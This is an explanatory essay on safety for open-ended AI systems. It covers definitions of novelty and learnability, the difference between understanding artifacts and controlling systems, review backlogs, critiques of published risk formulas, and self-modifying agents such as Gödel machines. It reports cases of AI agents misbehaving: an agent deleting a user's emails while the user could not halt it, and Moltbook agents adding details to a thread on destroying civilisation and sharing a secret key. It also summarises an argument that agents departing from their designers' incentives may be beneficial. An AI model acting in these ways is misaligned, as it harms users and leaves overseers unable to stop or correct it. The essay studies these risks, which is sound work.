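# Safety requirements for open-ended AI: designing systems whose output people can understand and control

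## What open-ended systems are and what it means to understand and control their output

An open-ended system keeps producing new things and never reaches a final product. Biological evolution is the standard example. It began with simple cells and went on to produce trees, eyes and human brains, which nobody could have predicted. Human science and technology seem to work similarly. In artificial intelligence, the term covers programs that keep generating other programs, designs, proofs, simulated worlds or new versions of themselves, usually by building on their own earlier output. Each thing such a system produces is called an artifact.

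Researchers want these systems because they might make discoveries that nobody knew to ask for, but this also makes them hard to supervise. The builder of a chess program can say in advance what a good result looks like and check for it, which isn't possible for artifacts that nobody has imagined yet. Designers therefore need to work out what they could require of an open-ended system before they switch it on, so that people can still understand its output and control the system after it has produced a million artifacts.

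### The basic loop

Most open-ended systems in AI run some version of one short loop. Imagine a program that designs gliders. It begins with an archive, a store of past artifacts, which at first holds a single crude glider. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a glider from the archive.
2. It varies that glider, say by lengthening a wing or moving the tail.
3. It judges the result. The new glider has to stay in the air for ten seconds in a simulator, and it has to differ enough from the gliders already in the archive.
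4. It stores the glider in the archive if it passes, so that later rounds can pick it.

The judging procedure is the acceptance gate. Ten seconds in a simulator is a proxy score, an easily measured stand-in for what the designers want, presumably a good aircraft. Nothing in the loop specifies what later gliders should look like.

The archive matters because it keeps artifacts that may prove useful later. A clumsy glider with a strange tail may turn out, five hundred rounds later, to be the ancestor of something excellent. Researchers call such artifacts stepping stones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in POET, a system that pairs simulated agents with obstacle courses, keeps mutating the courses, and occasionally moves an agent from one course to another. Agents moved this way went on to solve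 courses that agents trained directly on those courses could not.

Ordinary machine learning, by contrast, uses a method that *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search. The designer writes down a formal objective, and an algorithm adjusts a long list of numbers until the score on that objective is high. A directed glider program would be told to "fly as far as possible" and would stop being interesting once the distance stopped rising. In an open-ended search, the designer sets incentives and starting conditions, and the results the designer hopes for have to emerge from them indirectly. An early example is Tierra, a 1991 simulation in which self-copying programs shared one computer memory and the only goals were to survive and copy. The programmer wrote one replicator by hand, and evolution produced parasites that exploited it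 and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

One reason to accept this indirectness is that task-specific systems eventually have nothing more to learn from a finite set of challenges. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this limit as a "learning wall".

### A definition in terms of surprise

Even artificial life, the field that has studied open-endedness longest, still has no consensus definition of it, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). *TerraLingua* (2026) gives a reason: most definitions require researchers to name in advance the dimensions along which they will look for novelty, but open-ended systems are meant to produce novelty along dimensions that nobody foresaw.

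Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid part of this difficulty by defining open-endedness relative to an observer that watches the artifacts arrive and tries to predict the next ones. The observer could be a person, a group or another AI model. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

In symbols, the system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The observer has studied the first t of them and uses what they learned to predict some later artifact, X_T. The prediction loss ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[…] takes the average over chance. The two conditions are:

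- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at some point will always encounter later artifacts that are harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the past makes any later artifact easier to predict.

As a made-up example, suppose the loss is ℓ(t,T) = T − t. An observer who stopped after artifact 10 has an error of 10 on artifact 20 and 90 on artifact 100, so the system is novel. If the same observer studies five more artifacts, the error on artifact 20 drops to 5, so the system is also learnable. An observer who never stops studying always has an error of only 1 on the next artifact.

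Now suppose ℓ(t,T) = 2T − t. Both conditions still hold, but an observer who has studied every earlier artifact has an error of 21 on artifact 20 and 101 on artifact 100. Learnability in this sense therefore guarantees that study reduces error, but not by enough for the observer to keep up. The definition also doesn't specify how fast people can study. If the system has reached artifact T and people have studied up to artifact t, the two conditions put no limit on the review backlog of T − t artifacts.

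Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their version of learnability is strict, since it requires every extra artifact to reduce the expected error. They suggest a weaker version in which more history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. To prevent cheating, the observer must fix the loss without any knowledge of the system. The choice of loss determines what counts as "interesting", because it decides which features of an artifact matter. For example, a reader of research papers attends to the method and ignores the font. The definition therefore reduces the difficulty raised in *TerraLingua* but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide beforehand which kinds of surprise matter.

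### What the definition excludes and includes

Two imaginary televisions show why both conditions, novelty and learnability, are necessary. The first shows uniform random static. A viewer gets better at predicting it until they have learned its statistics. After that, the frames still differ, but they aren't novel in the relevant sense because the remaining uncertainty is all chance. The second television switches at intervals to a new channel with its own arbitrary distribution of images. It keeps surprising the viewer, but it isn't learnable because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

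Hughes and colleagues also exclude the foundation models of 2024, the large models trained on broad collections of text and images. Someone who could model the whole training set would eventually stop being surprised by the output. Such a model may still look open-ended to an ordinary person, who can't remember that much. Hughes and colleagues leave open the possibility that these models could be open-ended, since developers retrain them on new data and their output also depends on the context that people or programs give them.

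Their leading positive example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The artifacts are the successive policies (ways of playing) it produced during training. These policies were novel to experts because they included winning moves that a professional would hardly ever play. They were also learnable, because people who studied the program's games improved their results against it. Training then produced a further policy that beat the improved humans.

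Hughes and colleagues list several limits of the example. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find any policy novel. For an average player, the program's style eventually becomes too odd to learn from, and from then on the system is not open-ended for that player. A system can also keep surprising experts for years without ever finding a weakness in its own play. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

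### The observer and the time horizon

The AlphaGo case already shows that the same artifacts can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft and three onlookers:

| Observer | Novel? | Learnable? | Open-ended for this observer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse | Yes | No | No |
| A student of aerospace engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
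| A superintelligent alien who knows all about aircraft | No | Yes | No |

An AI system could serve as an observer, even of its own output, and a system with a far larger memory than ours could remain open-ended by its own measure long after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that, for safety, human observers have to come first. But a professional Go player and an amateur stop being able to follow AlphaGo's play at different points, so anyone who claims that people can follow a system should say which people.

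A system is finitely open-ended, with time horizon τ, if both conditions hold up to τ and may fail afterwards. It is infinitely open-ended if they hold on any timescale. One finite example is AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. A person watching its progress would have seen it gain abilities that were hard to foresee, in an order that made sense. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty began to level off after about one month of training, because the richness of the task space and the size of the neural network were limited. AdA's time horizon was therefore about a month. POET reaches a similar limit once its agents can solve every terrain the system can describe.

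A system can also stop being open-ended for an observer who forgets. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the earlier ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will get little from an article on the chain rule. A longer history then no longer helps, and the system stops being learnable for that reader even though the system itself has not changed.

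### An objection: surprise without progress

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, think this definition misses something important, because an agent can keep generating novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. For example, a glider program that adds ever more elaborate painted patterns, each building on the last, could meet both conditions for an observer who cares about paint without its gliders flying any better.

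Their alternative counts useful information. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions worth ρ on average. In symbols,

B_ρ = inf I(θ;A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ,

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and I(θ;A) is the mutual information between those facts and the action. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

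A player facing ten slot machines with different unknown payouts might learn each payout to the hundredth decimal place. But identifying the best machine takes at most log 10, or about 2.3, nats (a unit of information, like the bit), so the useful information is bounded and the environment is not open-ended. Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended environment with an infinite row of switches, where the player may turn on any finite number. Most switches cost money on average and roughly one in six pays, so the player can always increase their income by finding another good switch.

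Zhu and Van Roy's definition is clearly a better measure of progress than novelty plus learnability, at least for the simple choice problems (known as bandits) that they analyse. Its drawback for oversight is that it doesn't include a human, whereas the older definition at least includes someone trying to keep up with the system. A system could satisfy Zhu and Van Roy's definition perfectly even if nobody could keep up with it from the start.

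### Understanding an artifact and controlling a system

Understanding concerns the artifacts a system produces, while control concerns the system itself. An artifact is understandable when named people can explain it and predict what it does, to a stated standard. For the gliders, this might mean that two particular engineers can predict the stalling speed to within ten per cent. A system is controllable when people can steer it, stop it and undo its changes. In their list of things a designer needs assurance about, Ecoffet and colleagues include whether people can interpret an agent's behaviour and, as a separate item, whether they can safely turn the agent off.

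Animal breeders can control a trait without understanding it. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a long experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. Breeders can do this by choosing which foxes have offspring, and they don't need to know how genes or the brain produce tameness. People bred wolves into dogs long before the science of genetics existed.

Australia's cane toads are an example of the reverse, something people understand but can't control. People released them to solve a problem, but the toads didn't solve it and did great ecological damage. Biologists can now explain in detail what a cane toad does, but they can't undo the release. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a software case in which an agent began deleting a user's emails. The action was easy to describe, but the user could not halt it remotely.

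The toads also show that people can have one of the three parts of control and lack another. Whoever released the toads could have stopped releasing them on any day but could not undo the releases already made.

Understanding and control are still related. Shutting a system down takes very little understanding, but steering it takes more, because the person steering has to know which of two directions is better. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that overseers need to understand at least part of what new artifacts mean. They add that even if people understood every artifact, it would still be an open problem how to direct an open-ended system towards a goal without ending its open-endedness.

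### Requirements at the design stage

A design-stage requirement is a condition that the builders put into a system before it runs. A filter is added afterwards to catch bad artifacts. In the glider program, a filter might be an inspector who discards dangerous gliders after they are made. A design-stage requirement might be a rule that each new glider differs from its parent in only one part, or that the archive never deletes an ancestor, so that anyone can return to an earlier design. The inspector has to recognise danger in designs that nobody has seen before. The two rules don't depend on that, because they govern the process without specifying what future gliders will be like. Experiments are needed to find out whether such rules achieve much in practice.

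Hughes and colleagues write that solving the safety problems of open-ended systems amounts to the "minimum specifications of an open-ended system that we would want to build". On this view, a system that people can't understand or direct is a failed product.

For understanding, the claim follows from Hughes and colleagues' definition. If artifacts become so complex that people can no longer learn from them, the system is no longer open-ended for people. But this gives designers limited help, because a system is still learnable if more reading makes each artifact slightly easier to predict, even if no reader ever manages to explain one. The definition doesn't support the claim for control, since a system could be novel and learnable to everybody and still be impossible to switch off. Hughes and colleagues instead argue that control makes a system useful. Without direction, a system exploring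 all of mathematics or all proteins may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins. That seems right, but it is a reason to steer a system and offers little support for requiring that people can stop it or undo what it does.

### How the question arose, and the systems of 2026

The question grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, where researchers since Tierra have asked how evolution keeps innovating and how predictable its results are. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues connected that work to AI safety and believed they were the first to examine in detail how the two interact. They described a tension between creativity and control, and said they could offer few confident recommendations. Hughes and colleagues formally defined open-endedness in 2024 and tied safety to the human observer's ability to keep learning. In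 a 2025 paper, revised for a 2026 conference, Sheth and colleagues adopted that definition, applied it to agents built on large language models, and argued that safety work has to come before large-scale deployment.

Sheth and colleagues also say that fully open-ended AI is not yet widely used. They place existing systems on a continuum from static models, through agents with lasting memory, to fully open-ended agents. Many systems are moving along this continuum. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey agents that change themselves based on experience, and report that these are moving from research prototypes into deployed products. Some agents update the weights of the underlying model. Others leave the model unchanged and rewrite the prompts, memory, tools or control logic around it. The second kind of change is usually faster and easier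 to reverse.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest current example of the archive loop. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier agent that rewrites its own code. The archive starts with one self-modifying agent. In each round the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have had few working offspring so far. The parent writes a modified version of itself, and the system tests that version on a set of tasks and adds it to the archive. Unlike its predecessor, the agent can also edit the part of itself that proposes the edits. In the main experiments it could not change the underlying language model, the tasks, the evaluation procedure or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

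*TerraLingua* is open-ended in a different way. Its language-model agents share a simulated ecology with no predefined objective, and a separate AI "anthropologist" later interprets what they did.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a stricter test that would exclude most of these systems. They argue that present systems search within a vocabulary and success criteria that people supplied, and that real open-endedness requires inventing new concepts and judging which are worth keeping. Their example is a model with no exposure to mathematics that is shown five apples and seven chairs and comes up with the idea of number. They say no current system does this, although some programs already build reusable concepts within narrow formal languages. They may well be right about what counts as open-ended, but their test is a poor guide to when supervision gets difficult,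 since average players could not follow AlphaGo's play even though it never left the rules of Go.

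## Arguments that novelty makes control and understanding harder

Fully open-ended AI is not yet widely used, so concerns about it still rest mostly on argument. The earliest detailed argument, by Ecoffet and colleagues, starts from the premise that designers have little direct control over what an open-ended system eventually produces.

### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives, which can differ from one another. The ideal objective is what the designer actually wants. It includes safety even if nobody writes that down, since a person who wants a better aircraft also wants bystanders to be unharmed. Explicit incentives are the pressures the designer puts into the algorithm, such as the glider program's requirement of ten seconds in the air. Agent incentives are whatever the system's products in effect pursue,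 and they arise only when those products can themselves learn.

Ordinary machine learning also has a gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt may learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. But its designer at least tried to write down the goal, whereas the explicit incentive in an open-ended search is closer to a guess about which creative pressures will lead to good results. A designer who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward agents only for surviving and reproducing, and nobody could tell from that rule whether it would produce intelligence or something dangerous.

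An agent's incentives can drift away from the explicit ones. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, and the desire stayed the same while the surroundings changed. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

The designer of an open-ended AI system has been compared to the regulator of an economy, or to a body that funds research. A regulator sets taxes and rules, and firms then do things the regulator never imagined. The comparison is a good one, though less gloomy than it first sounds. Regulators can change the rules once they see the results, but by then the firms have already acted.

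Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that we should expect bad surprises, because small early changes in a complex system can have large effects much later, and a feature that evolved for one purpose may end up serving another. "Killer bees", for example, came from an attempt to increase honey production. But open-ended searches may have higher-level regularities that designers could learn to exploit. Biologists so far have mixed evidence on whether evolution would produce similar results if it ran again. Indirectness is therefore a reason control is difficult, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible, and Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim that it is.

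### Is it bad if agents outgrow their incentives?

Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution, which had no designer, as if someone had set it up in the hope of producing beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which doesn't seem to refer to intelligence or kindness. Evolution still produced humans, who then began to pursue their own goals and invented birth control, which lets them avoid reproducing.

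Ecoffet and colleagues see it as a success that humans stopped serving the evolutionary incentive to reproduce, though by the usual standards of AI safety it looks like a failure. A society ruthlessly organised around having as many descendants as possible would eliminate love, justice and most creative work as inefficient. They contrast humans with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine that converts the whole planet into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal. The machine might understand that its goal is trivial and pursue it anyway. If the explicit incentive is only a crude approximation of what the designer wants, an agent that departs from it may be better than one that follows it.

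Faithfully pursuing a bad proxy for the real goal isn't worth much, but evolution is weaker support for this point than it seems. The people who judge evolution's outcome got their values from the same process, so we should expect them to approve of it. The outcome was presumably bad for species that humans drove extinct, such as the dodo. There is also only one example of evolution producing an intelligence like ours, and no overseer stood to lose anything when humans diverged from what evolution selected for.

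Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that safety may depend on whether evolved agents would share human values or respect the moral worth of humans. Safety would be more likely if moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively correct, were true, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same conclusions as us. Philosophers still dispute moral realism, so a designer can't rely on it. Someone would have to tell good departures from bad ones, which requires understanding what the agent is doing.

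### Falling behind a system that people can still learn from

Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that once people can't learn from a system, it is no longer open-ended for them or of much use to them. Safety and usefulness would then both require systems that people can learn from, so developers would have a selfish reason to keep their systems understandable.

The weak point is the word "learn", as an invented example shows. Suppose people who have studied the first t artifacts predict artifact T with error ℓ(t,T) = ln(1 + T − t). This meets both conditions, since the error rises with T and falls with t. Suppose also that the system makes 10 artifacts a day and people study 6 a day, in order.

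| Day | Artifacts made | Artifacts studied | Review backlog | Error on the newest artifact | Days until people reach the newest artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 4.80 | 20 |
| 60 | 600 | 360 | 240 | 5.48 | 40 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 2,190 | 1,460 | 7.29 | 243 |

People in this example never stop learning. Their error on artifact 600 falls from 5.48 on day 60 to about 5.20 on day 70, after they have studied another 60 artifacts. But they fall further behind every day, and after a year they need eight months to reach the newest artifact. If they could study 10 a day, their error on the next artifact would stay at ln 2, or about 0.69. Both cases count equally as open-ended, but they differ in how fast artifacts are produced compared with how fast people study them.

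The example overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that people must examine artifacts one at a time. Hughes and colleagues note that human technology stays open-ended for us because we compress knowledge into forms our collective memory can hold. An engineer who understands lift doesn't need to examine every glider separately, so one good explanation might clear a hundred gliders from the backlog in an afternoon.

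The example is also optimistic in assuming that the rate of study stays constant. Ecoffet and colleagues worry about systems that invent new kinds of neural network. Most methods for understanding a network's inner workings need manual work and suit particular designs, so each new design might require new methods. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the task to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have not yet managed. A team that studies six artifacts a day this year might manage only two a day next year, even if the system doesn't speed up.

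Usefulness also depends less on understanding than Hughes and colleagues suggest. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts in the body. A company could sell an excellent glider that none of its engineers can explain, and have little commercial reason to slow down until they could. The argument from learnability therefore works at the extreme, where nobody can make sense of the artifacts, but long before that point a developer can profit from a system that its overseers no longer understand.

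### When a new idea changes the test

The backlog example assumes that people know how to judge an artifact once they get to it. Cao and Yang question this assumption, describing a "verifier gap". Sometimes the test is clear but slow, as when a new drug needs years of clinical trials. In other cases, a new concept changes what counts as a good answer. People saw the value of ideas such as entropy and the gene only after building theories, experiments and technologies around them, not because the ideas scored well on existing measures.

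An acceptance gate that keeps only artifacts whose value it can already measure will discard the most original ones. Cao and Yang therefore want systems to keep apparently useless concepts for a while and to extend their own evaluation methods. The second proposal is worrying for control, because a system that rewrites its own tests may gradually stop testing for what people care about.

However, Cao and Yang are writing about worth, and people can often rule out a harm without knowing what something is worth. An inspector can confirm that a new glider weighs less than a kilogram and can't hurt anyone much, even if nobody knows what its tail is for. This works only for harms that people already know how to describe. For example, nobody could have tested a program for being a computer virus before anyone had thought of computer viruses.

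### Seven risks, and how far they follow from novelty

Sheth and colleagues give the fullest list of what could go wrong:

1. The system is unpredictable, so people can't anticipate harmful results.
2. Creativity comes at the cost of control, and guidance that worked earlier needs constant updating.
3. Alignment, the fit between the system's behaviour and human values, may shift as the system develops.
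4. People struggle to reproduce results or trace them to a cause.
5. Long searches may waste resources. FunSearch, a program that looks for new mathematical methods, needed about a million iterations to find a useful way of packing items into bins.
6. New artifacts may arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and it may be unclear who is responsible for them.
7. Designers face an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety.

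Sheth and colleagues call unpredictability intrinsic to open-ended systems. They derive this from the novelty condition, which concerns an observer who has stopped studying the system. Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to inspect a system once and approve it permanently. It is a much weaker objection to continuous supervision, because an observer who keeps studying also benefits from learnability, the other half of the definition. In the glider example, such an observer could hold the error at 0.69 indefinitely.

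The formal derivation also contains an error. It assumes that a lower loss means the observer gave the artifact a higher probability, and infers that if the average loss rises, the average probability must fall. That doesn't follow, because both averages can rise together. With the usual logarithmic loss, an observer who always gives probability 0.5 to what happens has an average loss of 0.69. An observer who gives 0.9 seven times out of ten and 0.01 the other three times has a higher average loss, 1.46, but also a higher average probability, 0.63. The error matters little to the argument, because novelty is already defined as rising loss.

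Surprise may have little to do with harm. The glider program might produce shapes that nobody could have guessed, while a hard limit on weight keeps all of them harmless. Predicting that an artifact will stay within a limit is easier than predicting the artifact itself. Unpredictability becomes dangerous when people can't specify a limit that would prevent the harms they fear, or can't enforce it.

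The claim that open-ended systems are hard to trace combines two difficulties, one of which is reconstructing what happened. Sheth and colleagues argue that it's hard to recreate the system's internal states and the feedback it received. Developers could record all of this in a simulator, though. Hughes and colleagues describe the ancestry of an obstacle course in POET as a good guide to its current features, because each mutation is small. Reconstruction gets much harder when the system interacts with people or the live internet, since nobody can replay those interactions.

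It is also hard to work out what caused what, even with good records. Suppose an engineer suspects that one odd glider in round 50 led to a dangerous design in round 5,000. The engineer can delete that glider and run the program again, but small differences will spread until almost every later glider is different, so the comparison won't isolate the effect of the deletion.

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system has no fixed objective that people could compare with human values. Its values, in a loose sense, lie in how the whole process selects and builds on artifacts, which can change. The researchers concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that a system's alignment will shift, since neither is defined in terms of human values. A system could keep surprising people forever without becoming less benign. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems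 drift.

### A formula for safety over time

For Sheth and colleagues, safety is something that people have to establish again and again as the system runs. They express this in a formula. Let M_t stand for everything the observer has learned by time t, and let h(A) ≥ 0 be the harm that an artifact A does. The estimated risk of some future artifact is the harm that the observer expects from it:

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t].

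The artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails over time if there are moments t < t′ < t* such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

They describe an artifact that looks safe now but is followed by later ones that exceed the acceptable risk. Their formula doesn't quite match this description, because both estimates carry the subscript t, which means the same observer makes both at the same moment, with the same knowledge.

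For example, suppose the threshold is one expected injury a year. On day 30, engineers estimate 0.2 injuries for glider 400 and 3 for glider 900. Under the formula, this counts as a failure of certification, even though the engineers have foreseen the danger and can refuse to build glider 900. Now suppose they estimate 0.2 for both gliders, and glider 900 then injures five people. This doesn't count as a failure, because both estimates were below the threshold, but unforeseen harm is what Sheth and colleagues are worried about when they write about unpredictability.

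A simple repair would be to compare the estimate at time t with an estimate of the same artifact at a later time s, so that certification fails when R_t(A_T) ≤ ε but R_s(A_T) > ε. Another would be to compare the estimate with the harm that actually occurs. Both count the observer's mistakes as failures and give people a reason to review old approvals.

A second weakness, which changing a subscript wouldn't fix, is that the function h assigns harm to each artifact in isolation, while an open-ended system also uses artifacts to make later ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that store and reuse their experience, and argues that harmless information can become unsafe through reuse. The same text may be harmless as a passing remark, unsafe as a permanent memory, and critically unsafe once the agent has turned it into a rule for its own work,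 because it has gained authority that nobody decided to give it.

Chen and colleagues add that an update that proves useful in one situation shouldn't automatically be applied more widely. If an agent keeps whatever worked locally, it may keep habits that were safe only in the original situation. They present this as one possible way for an agent to drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. They also describe an asymmetry that affects whether people can undo changes. One successful path proves that an attack works, but to prove a recovery, people have to check all the relevant places where the bad influence might become active again.

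### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues picture speed, novelty and safety as the corners of a triangle. Speed is the rate at which the system makes new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They claim, without deriving it, that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse, and they call this trade-off structural. Their example is OpenClaw, a fast-growing agent ecosystem in which a security audit found many vulnerabilities. The audit's findings are consistent with the trade-off, but also with careless development.

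Taken literally, the claim is too strong. If the glider program's acceptance gate has a bug that lets dangerous gliders through, fixing it improves safety and need not reduce speed or useful novelty. Designers have to trade safety against speed or novelty only once the system is already about as good as they can make it.

A narrower version of the argument does follow from a few assumptions. Suppose that people must study every artifact before anyone uses it, that more novel artifacts take longer to study, and that the reviewers have H hours a day in total. If the system makes p artifacts a day and each takes c hours to study, a backlog grows whenever p × c exceeds H. With 60 hours a day and 10 hours per artifact, the limit is 6 artifacts a day. If greater novelty raises the study time to 12 hours, the limit drops to 5. Under these assumptions, designers must choose between speed, novelty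 and full review. They can avoid this tradeoff by hiring more reviewers or finding better explanations, so it depends partly on budget.

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different impossible triangle and do offer a derivation. They claim that a society of AI agents can't keep evolving, remain completely isolated from outside correction and stay safe all at the same time. They represent safe behaviour by an ideal probability distribution π* over everything the agents might write, and treat the agents as less safe the further their actual distribution moves from π*. In each round, the agents generate N samples and retrain on only those samples.

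The argument has three steps. First, processing data can't add information about where the data came from. If Θ_t is the agents' parameters in round t, then I(π*;Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*;Θ_t), which means an isolated system never gains information about what is safe. Second, rare safe behaviours drop out of the samples by chance. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 1,000 samples about 37 per cent of the time. Third, Wang and colleagues assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, retraining tends to make that behaviour rarer, so after enough rounds it may disappear.

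This is a plausible account of how safe habits could fade, but it doesn't prove that they must. The inequality allows the information to stay constant, and the third step is an assumption. According to the abstract, a safe, isolated, evolving society is impossible, but the formal corollary is only that such a system "typically" degrades. The measure of safety is also odd, because agents that repeated one harmless sentence forever would be very far from π*.

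Most importantly, the derivation depends on isolation, and open-ended systems don't have to be isolated. If the derivation is correct, it supports adding outside correction. It doesn't show that novelty itself gradually reduces safety, because neither novelty nor speed appears in it.

### Opposing views

Sheth and colleagues discuss three opposing positions, the first of which is that interacting agents may come to cooperate without anyone imposing it, so that open-ended systems partly regulate themselves. They reply that coordination isn't the same as safety, and that behavior seen in a controlled setting may not last over long periods with weak constraints.

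Wang and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and describe cases that seem to support this reply. In one, an agent started a thread listing steps for destroying human civilisation. Later participants neither objected nor reported it, and some added details. In a more ambiguous case, an agent posted a secret access key as a joke, and others warned against using it and recommended replacing it. Wang and colleagues class this as collusion because the replies played along with the joke, but one could equally see it as agents correcting each other. The cases show that mutual correction can fail, but not how often, because Wang and colleagues selected them. They also concern conversations, whereas the mathematical argument concerns retraining.

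A second opposing view is that open-ended methods make AI more robust. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* argues that agents trained on an endless variety of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and partners. Sheth and colleagues accept that this is an important benefit, but argue that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict.

Both sides can be right because their arguments apply to different stages. A developer can take one agent from an open-ended process, freeze it and test it like any other model. The training may also have made that agent more robust. Backlogs and expiring approvals are problems while the process is still running. Even the frozen agent may have weaknesses, like the Go programs that amateurs can learn to beat.

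The third position is that open-ended systems may be so hard to constrain that safety measures will either fail or work only by destroying the creativity that made the systems worth building. Excessive caution could also delay valuable discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two imaginary societies. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may work on and whom they may tell, and progress suffers badly. They don't know where the best balance lies.

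Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want broad limits on development, and that finding risks early can prevent clumsy regulation later. This addresses the worry that constraints would hold back development, but hardly addresses the worry that they wouldn't work. If constraints don't work, studying the risks earlier won't change that. A better answer to the second worry is that people can still decide where to run such a system and what to connect it to. For example, a glider program that nobody can steer is fairly harmless in a simulator, but much less harmless if it controls a factory.

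### Which problems are special to open-ended systems

Sheth and colleagues claim that the risks of open-ended AI differ in kind from those of systems with bounded tasks. Their comparison is a little unfair because it sets open-ended AI against a static model with a fixed objective and one-off testing. Many agents in 2026 fall between the two, and Sheth and colleagues themselves say that several of the risks appear in weaker form in such agents.

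Some dangers don't depend on open-endedness. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk from ordinary frontier models into misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. A model can have all three without producing anything new. The frontier models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, which is below the framework's substantial level.

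The idea that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole is not new. According to *When Openness Fails* (2025), engineers in aerospace and the car industry already treat safety as a property of the entire system, including, for example, the connection between the brakes and the self-driving software. Sheth and colleagues borrow their approach to risk from the same tradition.

| Problem | Where else it occurs | What continuing novelty adds |
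|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue something other than the designer's aim | Any trained agent | The explicit incentive may never have described the aim |
| An approval goes out of date | Any agent that changes after approval | Later versions may be of a kind that no test covered |
| Safe parts interact badly | Aircraft, cars, software | The parts themselves keep changing |
| People can't find the cause of a result | Any agent that acts in a changing world | The cause may lie thousands of artifacts back |
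| Output exceeds the capacity to review it | Any fast automated process | Old output is a poor sample of new output |

The last row probably matters most. A payroll program may also produce far more than anyone can read, but its payslips are all of the same kind. An auditor who checks a random hundred out of ten thousand learns a good deal about the rest and can expect next month's to be similar, so the large backlog of unreviewed payslips doesn't matter much.

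An auditor of an open-ended system can take a random sample only of the gliders that already exist. Next year's gliders may include types that nobody has thought of and that fail in ways nobody has listed. Checking more of the existing gliders helps, but how much people can infer from them about later ones varies between systems and depends partly on how far each new artifact may depart from its parent.

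## What mathematical proofs say about checking a system's changes

A mathematical proof can cover outputs that a system hasn't produced yet, which an auditor can't sample. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, holds for triangles that nobody has drawn. Requiring a proof before accepting each change might therefore solve the problem of checking future outputs. Researchers have studied this idea for idealised programs, mostly self-modifying agents, but none of their results comes from observing a fully open-ended system.

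### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world and may do so poorly, and a proof searcher, which searches through possible rewrites and proofs. It also contains axioms, which are statements its proofs can assume. These describe the computer it runs on, its initial code, what the designers know about its surroundings, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

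The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now gives higher utility than carrying on as before. If it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may replace all of the old code, including the proof searcher. Carrying on as before includes the chance of finding a better program later, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every such switch is globally optimal for the given utility function, provided the axioms are consistent.

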